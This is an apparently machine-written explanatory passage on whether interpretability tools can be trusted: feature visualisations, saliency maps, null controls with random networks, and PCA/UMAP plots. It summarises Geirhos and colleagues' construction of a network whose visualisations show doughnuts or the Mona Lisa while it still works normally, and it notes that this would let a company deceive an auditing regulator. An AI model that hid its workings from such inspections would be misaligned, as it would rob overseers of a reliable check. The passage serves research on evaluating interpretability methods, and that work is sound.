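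No two teams analysed the data in the same way. For one hypothesis, 84 per cent of the teams reported a significant effect, and for three others about 6 per cent did. The teams were more divided over the remaining five, where between 21 and 37 per cent reported an effect. On average, a fifth of the teams disagreed with the majority.

The teams' maps were often much more alike before thresholding than their answers were. If one team's analysis gives a voxel a t value of 3.8 and another's gives 3.6, a threshold of 3.73 leaves the voxel coloured in one published map and grey in the other. If researchers also publish the unthresholded maps, readers can see how close the two results were.

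Comparing teams' results reveals conclusions that depend on one group's choices. It can't show which team is right, because nobody knows the correct answer for the gamblers' brains. It also can't detect errors that all the teams share, such as a fault in the scans or a mistaken belief about how blood flow relates to neural activity.

### Recording from the neurons themselves

To check the link between blood and neurons, researchers have to measure the neurons in another way. For *Neurophysiological investigation of the basis of the fMRI signal* (2001), Nikos Logothetis and colleagues put electrodes into the visual cortex of anaesthetised monkeys and recorded electrical activity during fMRI scans. They compared the blood signal with the rapid firing that neurons use to send messages and with slower changes in voltage, called local field potentials, which mostly reflect the input neurons receive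 and how they process it. Both were related to the blood signal, but the field potentials predicted it slightly better. A patch may therefore mark a place where neurons are receiving many messages but not sending many more than usual.

Roskies treats firing rates and local field potentials as the same thing, which oversimplifies this part of the uncertainty. The recordings support her broader claim that one patch is compatible with different kinds of neural activity. They also give researchers reason to believe that a real change in the signal is usually related to the activity of nearby neurons.

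Blood flow does not always follow local neuronal activity. In *Anticipatory haemodynamic signals in sensory cortex not predicted by local neuronal activity*, Yevgeniy Sirotin and Aniruddha Das (2009) trained monkeys on a task with a regular rhythm. They measured blood in the visual cortex with a camera and neuronal activity with electrodes. Blood flowed into the area in time with the expected trials, even in near darkness, and local neuronal activity did not predict this. Researchers who saw only the blood signal could have taken it for a response to something the monkeys saw. Correcting for multiple tests would not have removed the signal, because the change in the blood was real.

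Direct recording can catch this kind of error, but only where someone has placed an electrode. Doctors rarely put electrodes into human brains except to treat patients with conditions such as epilepsy, and even then the electrodes reach only a few places. For most coloured voxels in a map of a healthy person's brain, researchers have to assume that changes in blood and neural activity are related in much the same way as at the sites where someone has measured both.

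## Pictures generated to show what a network's units respond to

Researchers can record from every unit of a neural network, which they cannot do with the neurons of a human brain. But the activations alone don't show what a unit responds to. To find out, researchers can search a collection of photographs for the ones that activate the unit most. They can also use feature visualisation, in which a program generates a picture that activates the unit as strongly as possible.

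These pictures are often dreamlike and full of fur, eyes or curved lines. They look like things that activate the unit, and readers interpret each one roughly as "this unit responds to what is in the picture".

### From noise to a picture

Dumitru Erhan and colleagues introduced the idea in 2009. In *Feature Visualization* (2017), Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert popularised a version that produced much clearer pictures. They applied it to GoogLeNet, a network that sorts photographs into categories such as "feather" and "airplane". Most later experiments tested their version.

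The program starts with an image of random noise and feeds it to the network. For each pixel, it calculates how much the unit's activation would change if the pixel became slightly brighter. It then changes every pixel a little in the direction that raises the activation, and repeats the process. Olah and colleagues repeated it 2,560 times for each picture.

Suppose one pixel has a brightness of 0.50, and increasing it by 0.01 would raise the activation by 0.02. The slope is 0.02 / 0.01 = 2. With a step size of 0.05, the program adds 0.05 × 2 = 0.10, so the pixel's new brightness is 0.60. If another pixel has a slope of −1, the program darkens it from 0.50 to 0.45.

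With no other restriction, optimizing an image to activate a unit produces fine, meaningless patterns that activate it strongly. Olah and colleagues think these patterns are closely related to adversarial examples, which are images altered, often imperceptibly, to make a network give a wrong answer. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) investigates how to use the same procedure to make adversarial examples.

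To get a recognisable picture, researchers subtract a penalty for unnatural images:

x* = argmax [a(x) − λR(x)]

Here a(x) is the unit's activation for the image x, and R(x) measures how unnatural the image is, for example by adding up the differences between neighbouring pixels. The researcher chooses the weight λ. "Argmax" means the image that makes the expression in brackets largest, and x* is the picture the program displays.

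### What the penalties add

Suppose the program could choose among only three images. The last three columns show a(x) − λR(x) for three values of λ.

| Image | Activation | Roughness | λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine speckle | 9 | 6 | 9 | 3 | −9 |
| Fur | 7 | 2 | 7 | 5 | 1 |
| Smooth brown patch | 4 | 0.5 | 4 | 3.5 | 2.5 |

For the same unit, the program displays speckle when λ is 0, fur when it is 1 and a brown patch when it is 3. The fur picture does contain information about the unit, because a picture of bricks with the same roughness but an activation of 1 would score lower than the fur at all three settings. But the viewer sees fur rather than speckle because of the penalty.

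Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, show that subtracting λR(x) amounts to assuming that each image's probability is proportional to e^(−λR(x)). With λ = 1, the researcher in effect assumes that the fur is e⁴ (about 55) times as likely as the speckle, whatever the unit responds to. They conclude that the picture mixes the unit's meaning with the bias introduced by the penalty.

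Olah and colleagues describe three kinds of restriction. One penalises rapid changes between neighbouring pixels, which removes noise but also weakens genuine edges. Another shifts, rotates and rescales the image slightly at random before each step, by up to 16 pixels and 5 degrees in their main settings, so speckle patterns that depend on exact pixel positions lose their effect. The strongest uses a separate model that has learned what photographs look like. It gives the most lifelike pictures, but Olah and colleagues warn that it may be unclear which parts came from the network under study and which from the separate model.

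Researchers also adjust the method itself, and an essay from Explainable Intelligent Systems points out that they keep changes that make the pictures easier for people to understand. Clear pictures are therefore poor evidence that a network's units respond to things people can understand. The essay adds that nobody has conclusively ruled out that networks use the fine patterns when they process ordinary photographs.

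### Decoders that produce scenes

A decoder is a second network that learns to turn activations back into images. Wu, Goodman and Ermon (2021), in *Improving Compositionality of Neural Networks by Decoding Representations to Inputs*, trained a classifier f and a decoder g together to make this quantity as large as possible:

log p(y | f(x)) + β × (1/L) × Σ log p(x | g(h))

The first term is high when the classifier gives the image x its correct label y. The second is high when the decoder can rebuild x from the activations h of each of the network's L layers, and β sets the weight of this second term. The decoder's output looks like a photograph because it was trained to reproduce photographs.

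With pictures of celebrities, the decoded faces kept features that mattered for the classifier's task, such as a hat, but varied in face shape and hair colour. So a decoded picture of a blonde woman in a hat doesn't show that the activations specified blonde hair. The training formula also doesn't require the classifier to give the decoded picture the same label as the original.

Many different images can produce the same activations. *Unconditional CNN denoisers contain sparse semantic representation of images* (2025) studies a representation made of activations averaged over the whole image. If a unit's activation is 0.2 on the left of an image and 0.8 on the right, the average is 0.5, and swapping the two values doesn't change it. The paper's method therefore samples from the images that match the averages. By comparing several samples, a reader can see which details stay the same and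 which vary.

*FeatInv* (2025) uses a diffusion model, which makes images by gradually removing noise, to decode activations from already trained networks. Newer decoders make better pictures but don't restore information the network has discarded. As *Generation as Reverse Encoding* (2026) notes, deeper layers keep what an image is about but lose its appearance and spatial detail, and a decoder has to supply more of the picture as its input becomes more abstract. The most lifelike details may therefore depend least on the activations.

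### Can people predict activations from the pictures?

If a generated picture shows what a unit responds to, people who have studied it should be able to predict which photographs will activate the unit. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested this with GoogLeNet in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. Participants saw reference images that activated a channel very strongly or very weakly. They then chose which of two new photographs activated it strongly, so guessing would be right half the time. The references were either pictures made with Olah and colleagues' method or photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images.

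In the main experiment, ten participants chose correctly 82 per cent (±4) of the time with generated references and 92 per cent (±2) with photographs, where the margins are two standard errors. Without references they did little better than chance. With photographs they were also more confident, and they gave correct answers 3.7 seconds faster on average.

A second experiment, with 23 participants, found no significant difference between people who knew about such networks and people who did not. With only one reference image, accuracy fell to 65 per cent for generated pictures and 73 per cent for photographs. Borowski and colleagues had included the photographs only as a simple baseline.

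The photographs had an advantage because they came from the same collection as the test images and so looked more like them. Defenders of feature visualisation could also reply that it has a different purpose. Olah and colleagues argued that a generated picture can separate what activates a unit from what merely accompanies the cause. Dog eyes usually appear in dog faces, for example, so photographs alone may not show whether a unit responds to the eye or the whole face.

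In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this argument. They took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two copies, each with a square patch covering a different part. In one copy the patch lowered the activation as much as possible, and in the other as little as possible. Participants chose the copy they thought still activated the unit more. The team recruited 323 people online, assigned each to one kind of reference image, and excluded anyone who failed its attention checks. Two of the researchers also did the task as experts.

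| Reference images | Online participants correct | Experts correct |
|---|---|---|
| Generated pictures | 67% | 69% |
| Photographs | 67% | 73% |
| Both | 67% | 68% |
| Photographs blurred except for one patch | 66% | 70% |
| None | 60% | 62% |

The generated pictures helped, but no more than photographs did. People were right 60 per cent of the time without references, so the generated pictures added only about seven percentage points. This result weakens the case for generating pictures more than the first did, because the task tested the ability that was supposed to justify them.

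*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested whether larger networks have clearer units, as they might because they have more units to divide the work among. The study repeated the first kind of task with 767 units from nine networks. The networks ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million adjustable numbers, to one with 89 million, and some had learned from 400 million images instead of about one million. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed the quality checks.

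With photographs as references, people were right about 80 per cent of the time for all the networks, and none of the newer networks was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet. Generated pictures were again less helpful than photographs, even for a network that researchers had trained to resist adversarial examples. They worked better for that network than for the others, which fits the idea that adversarial patterns spoil the pictures.

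These tasks used test photographs that activated the unit as strongly or as weakly as possible. When Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel chose somewhat less extreme photographs for two of the networks, accuracy dropped sharply. They tried generated references on one of the two, and people did little better than guess. A picture of what a unit responds to most is apparently a poor guide to its more moderate responses.

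### A network with false pictures

People might misread even an accurate picture. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) investigated whether the pictures themselves are accurate by building networks that produced misleading ones. They replaced a GoogLeNet unit that responded to feathers with one that still responded to feathers in photographs but produced a picture of a doughnut under feature visualisation.

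To do this, they added a small classifier that distinguishes photographs from generated images, including the noise that the generating program starts with. Call its output E, which is 1 for a photograph and 0 for a generated image. Let F be the activation of the original feather unit, D that of a doughnut unit, and k a large number. The new unit's activation is then

A = max(0, D − kE) + max(0, F − k(1 − E)).

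If k = 100 and a photograph of a feather gives F = 8, D = 1 and E = 1, the first term is max(0, 1 − 100) = 0 and the second is max(0, 8 − 0) = 8, so the new unit behaves like the feather unit. If a generated image gives F = 1, D = 6 and E = 0, the first term is 6 and the second is 0. A program that generates images to raise A therefore produces pictures of doughnuts.

Geirhos and colleagues altered GoogLeNet so that the picture generated for each unit in its last layer was that of another unit. They could also make a unit's picture show the Mona Lisa. The network's accuracy on ImageNet fell slightly, from 69.1 to 68.7 per cent, because a classifier they had added made a few mistakes.

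A second method, which needed no classifier, relied on the fact that generated pictures usually activate units far more strongly than photographs do. The researchers added units that stay at zero for photographs and become active only when activations exceed the range photographs produce. In a different network, this made the pictures for all 512 units in one layer nearly identical without changing the network's accuracy.

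Only someone who can alter the network can manipulate its visualisations in this way, and Geirhos and colleagues don't know whether anyone ever will. But if a regulator relied on feature visualisation to audit a company's network, the company could choose what the regulator saw.

### Different paths in an ordinary network

Geirhos and colleagues then looked for a similar split between photographs and generated pictures in an unaltered GoogLeNet. Researchers had already tested heat maps against controls that used random weights instead of learned ones, but feature visualisation had no well-established check.

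The researchers used units in the last layer because each one stands for a known category, which gave them something to check the pictures against. If a generated picture for "cat" shows what the network looks for in cats, it should activate much the same units in earlier layers as photographs of cats do. They measured how similar the pictures' activations were to those of photographs in each layer, on a scale where 1 meant as similar as two photographs from the same category and 0 meant as similar as two from different categories.

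The score was close to 0 through the first two thirds of the layers, where the activations for a photograph of a cat were about as similar to those for a generated cat picture as to those for a photograph of a pizza. The similarity rose only in the last third. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that the network processes generated pictures and photographs along largely different paths, so the generated pictures do not explain how it processes photographs.

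The low scores in the middle layers are more worrying than those in the earliest layers, which detect colour and fine texture, because a picture could reasonably differ from a photograph in those respects. Still, the test covered only one method and the last layer of one network. A picture made for a unit in an early layer passes through fewer steps, so it may not have the same problem.

### What a maximum can reveal

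Geirhos and colleagues also proved that no improvement in the pictures can solve the problem if all they show is the image that activates a unit most. Two units that each look at two pixels illustrate the proof. The pixels have brightnesses x and y between 0 and 1, and the units' activations are

f(x, y) = 0.9x + 0.1y

g(x, y) = 0.1x + 0.9y.

| Left pixel x | Right pixel y | f | g |
|---|---|---|---|
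| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Units f and g both reach their maximum of 1 when both pixels are white and their minimum of 0 when both are black. Perfect feature visualisation would therefore give the same two pictures for both units. But f depends mostly on the left pixel and g mostly on the right, so when only the left pixel is white, f is close to its maximum and g is close to its minimum. A researcher who has seen only the pictures cannot tell which unit she is looking at.

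She could always predict 0.5, halfway between the minimum and the maximum, and never be wrong by more than 0.5. The theorem shows that for neural networks in general, no rule for reading the pictures can guarantee a smaller error, or a correct answer about whether an activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum. The result holds even if she knows that the activation never falls as a pixel gets brighter. The pictures would be enough if she knew that the activation followed a straight line and depended on a single number, but units in image networks depend on thousands of pixels.

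The theorem rules out a guarantee, but it doesn't show that the pictures mislead people about most units. Borowski's participants were right 82 per cent of the time, so typical units are evidently not the worst case. But the participants were choosing between extreme photographs, and the near-chance results for less extreme ones are the kind of failure the proof allows.

### Suggesting hypotheses

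Geirhos and colleagues recommend feature visualisation for exploring a network, but not for confirming a claim about one. They advise researchers to combine it with photographs and other methods. Olah and colleagues had written in 2017 that feature visualisation would never give a completely satisfactory understanding by itself.

One of their own examples shows how to use the method well, by treating a picture as a hypothesis and checking it against other pictures and photographs. The picture for one unit seemed to show the top of a dog's head, with two eyes. They then generated several pictures at once, adding a term to the formula that rewarded differences between them. Some of the new pictures had no eyes, which suggested that the unit responded to the texture of fur. The photographs that activated the unit broadly supported this, including one of a spoon whose colour and texture resembled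 dog fur.

Photographs are not a perfect check either. Geirhos and colleagues cite work showing that someone can manipulate which photographs activate a unit most. Researchers who want to confirm that a unit responds to fur should decide in advance which new images would count against the idea, then measure how strongly they activate the unit.

### Newer methods

Since these experiments, researchers have changed both what they visualise and how they keep the pictures natural. Some units have no single meaning, such as one Olah and colleagues found that responded to cats, foxes and cars. Many researchers now use sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express a layer's activations as a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. They hope each feature will have one meaning. *SALVE* (2025) applies the older procedure to such features, with similar penalties and random shifts,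 and *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) extends it to features inside diffusion models.

The study of nine networks assumed that individual units are the right things to interpret. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that testing single neurons can hide differences between networks, because some networks mix more features into each neuron than others do. So the finding that newer networks are no easier to interpret may not hold for their features.

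In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) report that existing methods often produce unrecognisable images with repetitive patterns. Their own method generates pictures that produce activations statistically similar to those from real photographs. *DEXTER* (2025) searches for a text prompt that makes a diffusion model generate a picture that activates the chosen units.

Zhou and colleagues guide a diffusion model with the feature's activation instead of a text prompt. Their method is meant to produce each image x with a probability proportional to p(x) × e^(βs(x)), where p(x) is how common such an image is among natural images, s(x) is the feature's activation and β sets how much the activation counts. With β = 0.5, an image with an activation of 6 should be e², or about 7.4, times as likely to be produced as an equally common image with an activation of 2. The method produces a range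 of images rather than a single maximum, so the proof by Geirhos and colleagues does not apply directly. But Zhou and colleagues set the strength of the guidance to match the photographs that activated the feature most, so the images still show only strong responses.

They compared their method with two others on 100 features of DINOv3, a recent vision network. Four people and two AI systems rated sets of four pictures for how clearly they conveyed a shared meaning, without knowing which method had produced them. On a scale from 1 to 4, the human raters gave the new method an average of 2.92 and the older ones 1.92 and 1.95. But the raters did not have to predict activations or compare the pictures with photographs, so the study does not show whether the new method would do better on Borowski's task.

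In another experiment, Zhou and colleagues generated four pictures with the help of a text prompt, varying how closely each picture matched it. The pictures looked very different but activated the same feature about equally, with activations between 16.1 and 17.7. Zhou and colleagues also acknowledge that their model of natural images may favour realistic pictures and miss unnatural patterns that matter to the network.

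*Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) describes a method that uses no generated picture. The researchers give a vision network a blank white image, raise one feature's activation, and have a language model describe what the image seems to contain. Since the white image contains no objects, a description of fur must come from the raised feature or from the language model's tendencies. Repeating the test with other features raised, or with none, would help distinguish the two.

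## Heat maps that mark what a network responded to

A saliency map, or heat map, colours each pixel in an image by how much it affects the network's output. It concerns a single output for a single image, whereas feature visualisation concerns what a unit responds to in general. If a network labels a photograph "bird", the map is supposed to show whether that label depends on the bird or on the branch it is sitting on.

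The programs that generate pictures for a unit calculate a slope for every pixel and then change the image. A saliency map leaves the image alone and displays the slopes. Karen Simonyan and colleagues introduced the basic version in 2014:

Mᵢ = |∂S/∂xᵢ|

Here xᵢ is the brightness of pixel i, and S is the network's score for a label such as "bird". The gradient ∂S/∂xᵢ is how fast the score changes as the pixel gets slightly brighter. The absolute value bars remove the minus sign from negative gradients, and the program paints large values bright and small ones dark.

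### A map for three pixels

Suppose an image has only three pixels, and the network is a linear model with the score

S = 2x₁ − 3x₂ + 0.5x₃.

A linear model might score a three-pixel image using the weights 2, −3 and 0.5. If the pixels have brightnesses of 0.8, 0.1 and 0, the score is 1.6 − 0.3 + 0 = 1.3. Brightening the second pixel from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers the score to 1.0, so the slope for that pixel is −0.3 / 0.1 = −3. Each pixel's slope equals its weight, and the map shows the slopes without their signs, as 2, 3 and 0.5. The second pixel is therefore the brightest on the map, although it is nearly black in the image. A linear model gives the same map for every image, but in a neural network the slopes vary because different images activate different units.

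This map shows how sensitive the score is to each pixel. Some methods multiply the slope by the pixel's brightness to show how much of the score comes from each pixel. That gives 1.6, −0.3 and 0, which add up to the score of 1.3. The two maps are quite different, so a reader needs the key to know what a bright pixel means.

Slopes can also mislead when a score levels off. Suppose a score is twice the brightness of one pixel but cannot go above 1. At a brightness of 0.9 the slope is zero, so the pixel is black in the gradient map, although the whole score depends on it. A method called integrated gradients averages the slopes between a baseline image, usually a black one, and the actual image, then multiplies the average by the change in brightness. Here the slope is 2 up to a brightness of 0.5 and zero above that, so the average is about 1.11. Multiplying it by 0.9 gives 1, the full score.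 In the three-pixel model, integrated gradients with a black baseline gives the same map as multiplying each slope by the brightness.

### Maps that copy the image

The next table shows what happens to the three-pixel maps if random weights of −1.5, 1 and 2 replace the learned ones.

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Gradient, learned weights | 2 | −3 | 0.5 |
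| Gradient, random weights | −1.5 | 1 | 2 |
| Gradient × brightness, learned weights | 1.6 | −0.3 | 0 |
| Gradient × brightness, random weights | −1.2 | 0.1 | 0 |

Without the minus signs, the brightest pixel on the gradient map is pixel 2 for the learned weights and pixel 3 for the random ones. But when the slopes are multiplied by brightness, both maps have a bright first pixel, a dim second one and a black third one, just like the image. A black pixel stays black on such a map whatever the weights are. If the image is a white digit on a black background, the map will show the digit even if the network cannot tell one digit from another.

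A map like this is meant to represent how the network uses a photograph, and that use has no appearance. The map looks right because it resembles the photograph, so a viewer who recognises a bird in it may only be seeing the photograph again.

### Randomising weights and labels

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) introduced a randomised control for these maps in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They ran each method on a trained network and on the same network with random weights. If the map hardly changes, it can't help anyone find out what the network has learned.

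The main experiment used Inception v3, a network that classifies photographs, and randomised it in 17 stages from the output layer down to the input. Other tests used smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and on pictures of clothes.

| Method | What it displays | Effect of random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Slope of the score for each pixel | Map changes: pass |
| Grad-CAM | Coarse map of the last convolutional layer, weighted by each channel's effect on the score | Map changes: pass |
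| Guided Backprop | Gradient, with negative values set to zero at each step back through the network | Map barely changes: fail |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Guided Backprop multiplied by Grad-CAM | Map barely changes: fail |
| Gradient × input, integrated gradients | Slopes multiplied by brightness | Signs change, but the outline of the image remains: mixed |

The mixed result matches the three-pixel model, in which the random weights reversed the signs of the multiplied maps but kept their pattern. With signs included, the correlation between the old and new maps fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised, but the bird was still recognisable by eye after several stages. Grad-CAM's pass is less clear than it looks in the table, because on one measure of similarity its maps changed about as little as those of the two methods that failed.

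In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images, so that a picture of a zero might be labelled "seven". The networks memorised more than 95 per cent of these labels but did no better than chance on new images. The Guided Backprop maps did change, but they still highlighted most of the digit, and someone who saw only the map could have thought it a sensible explanation. Adebayo and colleagues argue that a method does not explain how CT scans relate to diagnoses if it gives the same explanation when the diagnoses are assigned at random.

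"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, a program that marks sharp changes in brightness. An edge detector uses no network and no training data, but its output looked very similar to some of the saliency maps. Given a photo of a bird, it outlines the bird, and a viewer who expects the network to rely on the bird will take the outline as confirmation.

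A small untrained network shows where such edges can come from. Suppose a row of pixels has brightnesses of 1, 1, 1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2. Each of five neurons takes two neighbouring pixels as input, subtracts twice the right one from the left one, and replaces a negative result with zero. Before that last step the results are −1, −1, 0.6, −0.2 and −0.2, so only the neuron at the edge is active. If the network's output is the sum of the five activations, only the two pixels at the edge have nonzero slopes, so even the plain gradient map marks the edge without any training. Adebayo and colleagues derived the same effect for a network with one convolutional layer and suggested that it may carry over to deeper ones.

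### What the test can get wrong

Guided Backprop may have failed partly because of the images. A picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so an accurate map of a trained network and a map of a random network could both show it. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, therefore designed tasks for which they knew what the map should show. In one, they put together photographs of objects from two groups, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object from the first group. With both Guided Backprop and the plain gradient, the maps for the trained network highlighted the espresso, while those for a random network highlighted both objects, so both methods passed.

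This shows that Guided Backprop is not just an edge detector. The earlier failure still matters, because a user with an ordinary photograph and no known answer can't tell whether the map reflects the network. Yona and Greenfeld also relied on example maps instead of a numerical comparison. They concluded that the test may be too weak to show which methods are better.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, objected that random noise scores very well on these checks. The usual similarity measures depend on whether two maps vary together, and two maps of random dots do not. A method that ignored the network and produced random dots would therefore seem highly sensitive to the network's weights. Gradient maps of deep networks are noisy, which may account for part of their success on the checks.

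Their other main objection concerns the order of randomisation. If the lower layers do not respond to the smooth surface of a lake, the lake can't affect the output, whatever happens in the layers above. An accurate map should therefore keep the lake dark even when the top layers are random. A good map may change only a little in the early stages, but it should look different by the time every layer is random. The Guided Backprop maps still looked the same at that point.

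In an intervention test, Binder and colleagues also blurred the regions that each map marked as most important and measured how far the network's score fell. Guided Backprop predicted the effect of blurring better than the plain gradient or integrated gradients, although it had done worse on the randomised control. The two results are compatible because, if most photographs show one object in the middle, an outline of that object is a good guide to where blurring will lower the score, even if the outline depends little on the network.

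Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the test. One version averages the maps of 50 slightly altered copies of the image to remove noise. The gradient methods then did worse, and the largest gap between methods shrank slightly, from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another. So noise explains some of the difference Adebayo and colleagues found, but most of it remained after averaging.

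Their other version randomises the whole network and measures how much more complex the map becomes:

q = (complexity after − complexity before) / complexity before

Complexity here means how evenly the map's values spread over their range. If complexity rises from 2.0 to 2.5, q is 0.25. Hedström and colleagues applied this measure to ten methods on four combinations of network and image collection. No method did best on all four combinations, and none produced maps as complex as pure noise, even when every weight in the network was random.

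### Recent benchmarks

The randomised control is now one of many standard measures. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review of ways to evaluate explanations, includes it and notes that researchers can apply it to other kinds of explanation if they can measure similarity. *AGOP as Explanation* (2026) compares saliency methods with a map of random values, a baseline that any useful method should beat.

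No method has emerged as the best. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026), a review of Grad-CAM and its relatives, finds that papers do not share a common benchmark and that different methods improve different parts of the procedure. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) compares 13 methods on convolutional networks and on vision transformers, a newer design that processes an image as a set of patches. Each family of methods relies on assumptions about the network's structure that modern transformers do not satisfy. A good result on an older network is therefore weak evidence that a method will work on a current one.

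*Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) finds that heat maps do not consistently get better at marking the right place in the image as networks get larger. This kind of test can penalise an accurate map, however. If a network used the grass in the background to identify a dog, a map that marks the grass is accurate about the network even though it misses the dog.

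### Plausible findings in random networks

Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that saliency maps are one case of a wider problem. The title refers to the brain scan of a dead salmon that seemed to show activity because the statistics were uncorrected. They collect reports that many methods produce plausible explanations for random networks, including sparse autoencoders and searches for circuits (the parts of a network that carry out a particular task).

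Their own demonstration uses BERT, a network that processes text. They gave all its weights random values, fed it 300 sentences from film reviews and recorded the activations. Then they trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property from activations, to tell positive reviews from negative ones. The probe did better than guessing, although the network had never learned anything about language.

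The probe's success is easier to explain than the salmon result. A random network still turns different words into different numbers, so a probe can learn which numbers go with "wonderful" and which with "awful". The information is in the activations, but it would be wrong to conclude that the network had learned to recognise sentiment.

Méloux and colleagues propose testing each finding against the same analysis of random networks. Let B be the number of random networks, and m the number that score at least as well as the trained one. The p-value is

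p = (1 + m) / (B + 1).

The test compared the trained network with 20 random networks. If none of them matches it, p is 1/21, or about 0.048, just under the usual 5 per cent threshold. If one does, p is 2/21, or about 0.095, and the result is not significant.

They tried this on three probing tasks. For sentiment, every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random networks, although the later layers seemed to be starting to do better. For parts of speech, such as noun and verb, only the middle layers were distinguishable from the random networks, and they beat them by a much smaller margin than they beat guessing.

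The third task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using Pythia-160m, a small language model. This time the researchers kept the embeddings, the learned numbers that initially represent each piece of text, and randomised only the layers after them. The embeddings already contained some geographic information, but by the final layers the trained model did clearly better than the random ones, so its layers had added more. The test therefore ruled out some findings but not others, as a useful control should.

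The result depends on the choice of control. A comparison with random embeddings would have made it seem that the later layers added geographic information that was already there at the start. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026), which tests claims about directions in a model's activations, uses two controls. One is a random direction with the same statistical spread as the activations. The other repeats the whole fitting procedure with shuffled labels, and it was the stricter control and the one that separated real effects from artefacts.

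### When several explanations fit

Méloux and colleagues call passing such a test "a very low bar". Their more basic concern is that the data often fit more than one explanation. Statisticians call an explanation identifiable if every rival would lead to different observations.

Suppose a network has two units that both detect dogs, and it answers "dog" if either is active. One researcher finds that unit A is enough to produce the answer when B is off, and another finds the same for B when A is off. Both results are correct and would easily beat a random network. But if each researcher concludes that her unit is where the network recognises dogs, at least one of them is wrong. Switching off A alone would not settle the question, because B would still produce the answer, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that A does nothing.

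A gradient map has a similar weakness. If it marks a bird's beak, several accounts of what the network did with those pixels may fit the same gradients.

As a remedy, Méloux and colleagues suggest stating in advance which questions the explanation should answer, what form it may take, and how to measure its errors. The best explanation is then the one with the smallest average error. If several tie, the researcher should report the uncertainty instead of picking one. In the example of the two units, asking what happens when both are off would show that the network relies on the pair. Méloux and colleagues present this framework as tentative and do not claim that one explanation is correct for every purpose.

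*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient*, published in October 2026, reports an experiment that supports the view that beating a control is not enough. The researchers studied features that sparse autoencoders found in small language models, and labelled each feature with the word most over-represented among the places where it was active. This labelling test correctly rejected all 16 meaningless features they tried. They then removed 405 of the accepted features, one at a time, to see whether the model got worse at predicting the label word in particular. It did for 45 per cent of them, compared with 0.5 per cent of similar features with other labels.

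The labels were therefore informative, but the intervention test did not support more than half of them. Flaws in the test may partly explain this. In two of the four set-ups, it often gave the wrong result even for directions the researchers had chosen because they should affect the word. In the other two, it detected 90 per cent of such directions but supported only 40 per cent of the labelled features.

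## Activations drawn as points on a plane

A heat map shows how a network responded to one image. To see how a network sorts many inputs, researchers often draw a scatter plot with one dot for each input. If two inputs produce similar activations, their dots should lie close together. Scatter plots are attractive because people read position more accurately than shade or area. But a dot on a page has only two coordinates, while a layer of Mistral 7B, a language model (a network that predicts how a text continues), produces 4,096 numbers for each token, which is a word or part of a word.

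### From thousands of numbers to two

The activations for one input define a point in a space with one axis for each activation. As in ordinary geometry, the distance between two points is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their activations.

Principal component analysis, or PCA, keeps the directions in which the inputs differ most. A program finds the direction w₁ along which the points vary most, and then the direction w₂, at right angles to w₁, along which they vary most after that. If x is an input's list of activations and x̄ the average list over all inputs, the input's dot has the coordinates

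w₁ · (x − x̄) and w₂ · (x − x̄),

where the raised dot means multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results.

Suppose a network has three units, and PCA gives the directions w₁ = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and w₂ = (0, 0, 1). One input's activations differ from the average by 5, 0 and 2, so its coordinates on the plot are 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 0 = 3 and 2. A second input's activations differ from the average by 1, 3 and 2, so its coordinates are 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 3 = 3 and 2. Both inputs are plotted at the same point, although the distance between their activations is 5. PCA can reduce the distance between points but never increase it, so inputs far apart on the plot have activations at least that far apart, but inputs close together on the plot may not have similar activations.

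The methods t-SNE and UMAP are designed to keep each point's neighbours instead. UMAP links each point to its nearest neighbours, with stronger links for closer ones. It then moves dots on the plane until the links between them match the original links as closely as possible. t-SNE works similarly, using the probability that two points are neighbours. *Network Approaches for Charting the Transcriptomic and Epigenetic Landscape* notes that PCA preserves long distances but often separates groups poorly, and that t-SNE does not preserve the overall structure. According to *Neural manifold analysis of brain circuit dynamics in health and disease*, UMAP arguably preserves more of the overall structure than t-SNE.

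### Four points that cannot lie flat

Suppose each of four photographs activates a different unit at 0.707 and leaves the other three units at zero. The activations for any two photographs then differ by 0.707 in two units, so the distance between them is √(0.5 + 0.5) = 1. Four points can all be the same distance apart in three dimensions, where they form a pyramid with triangular faces, but not on a flat page.

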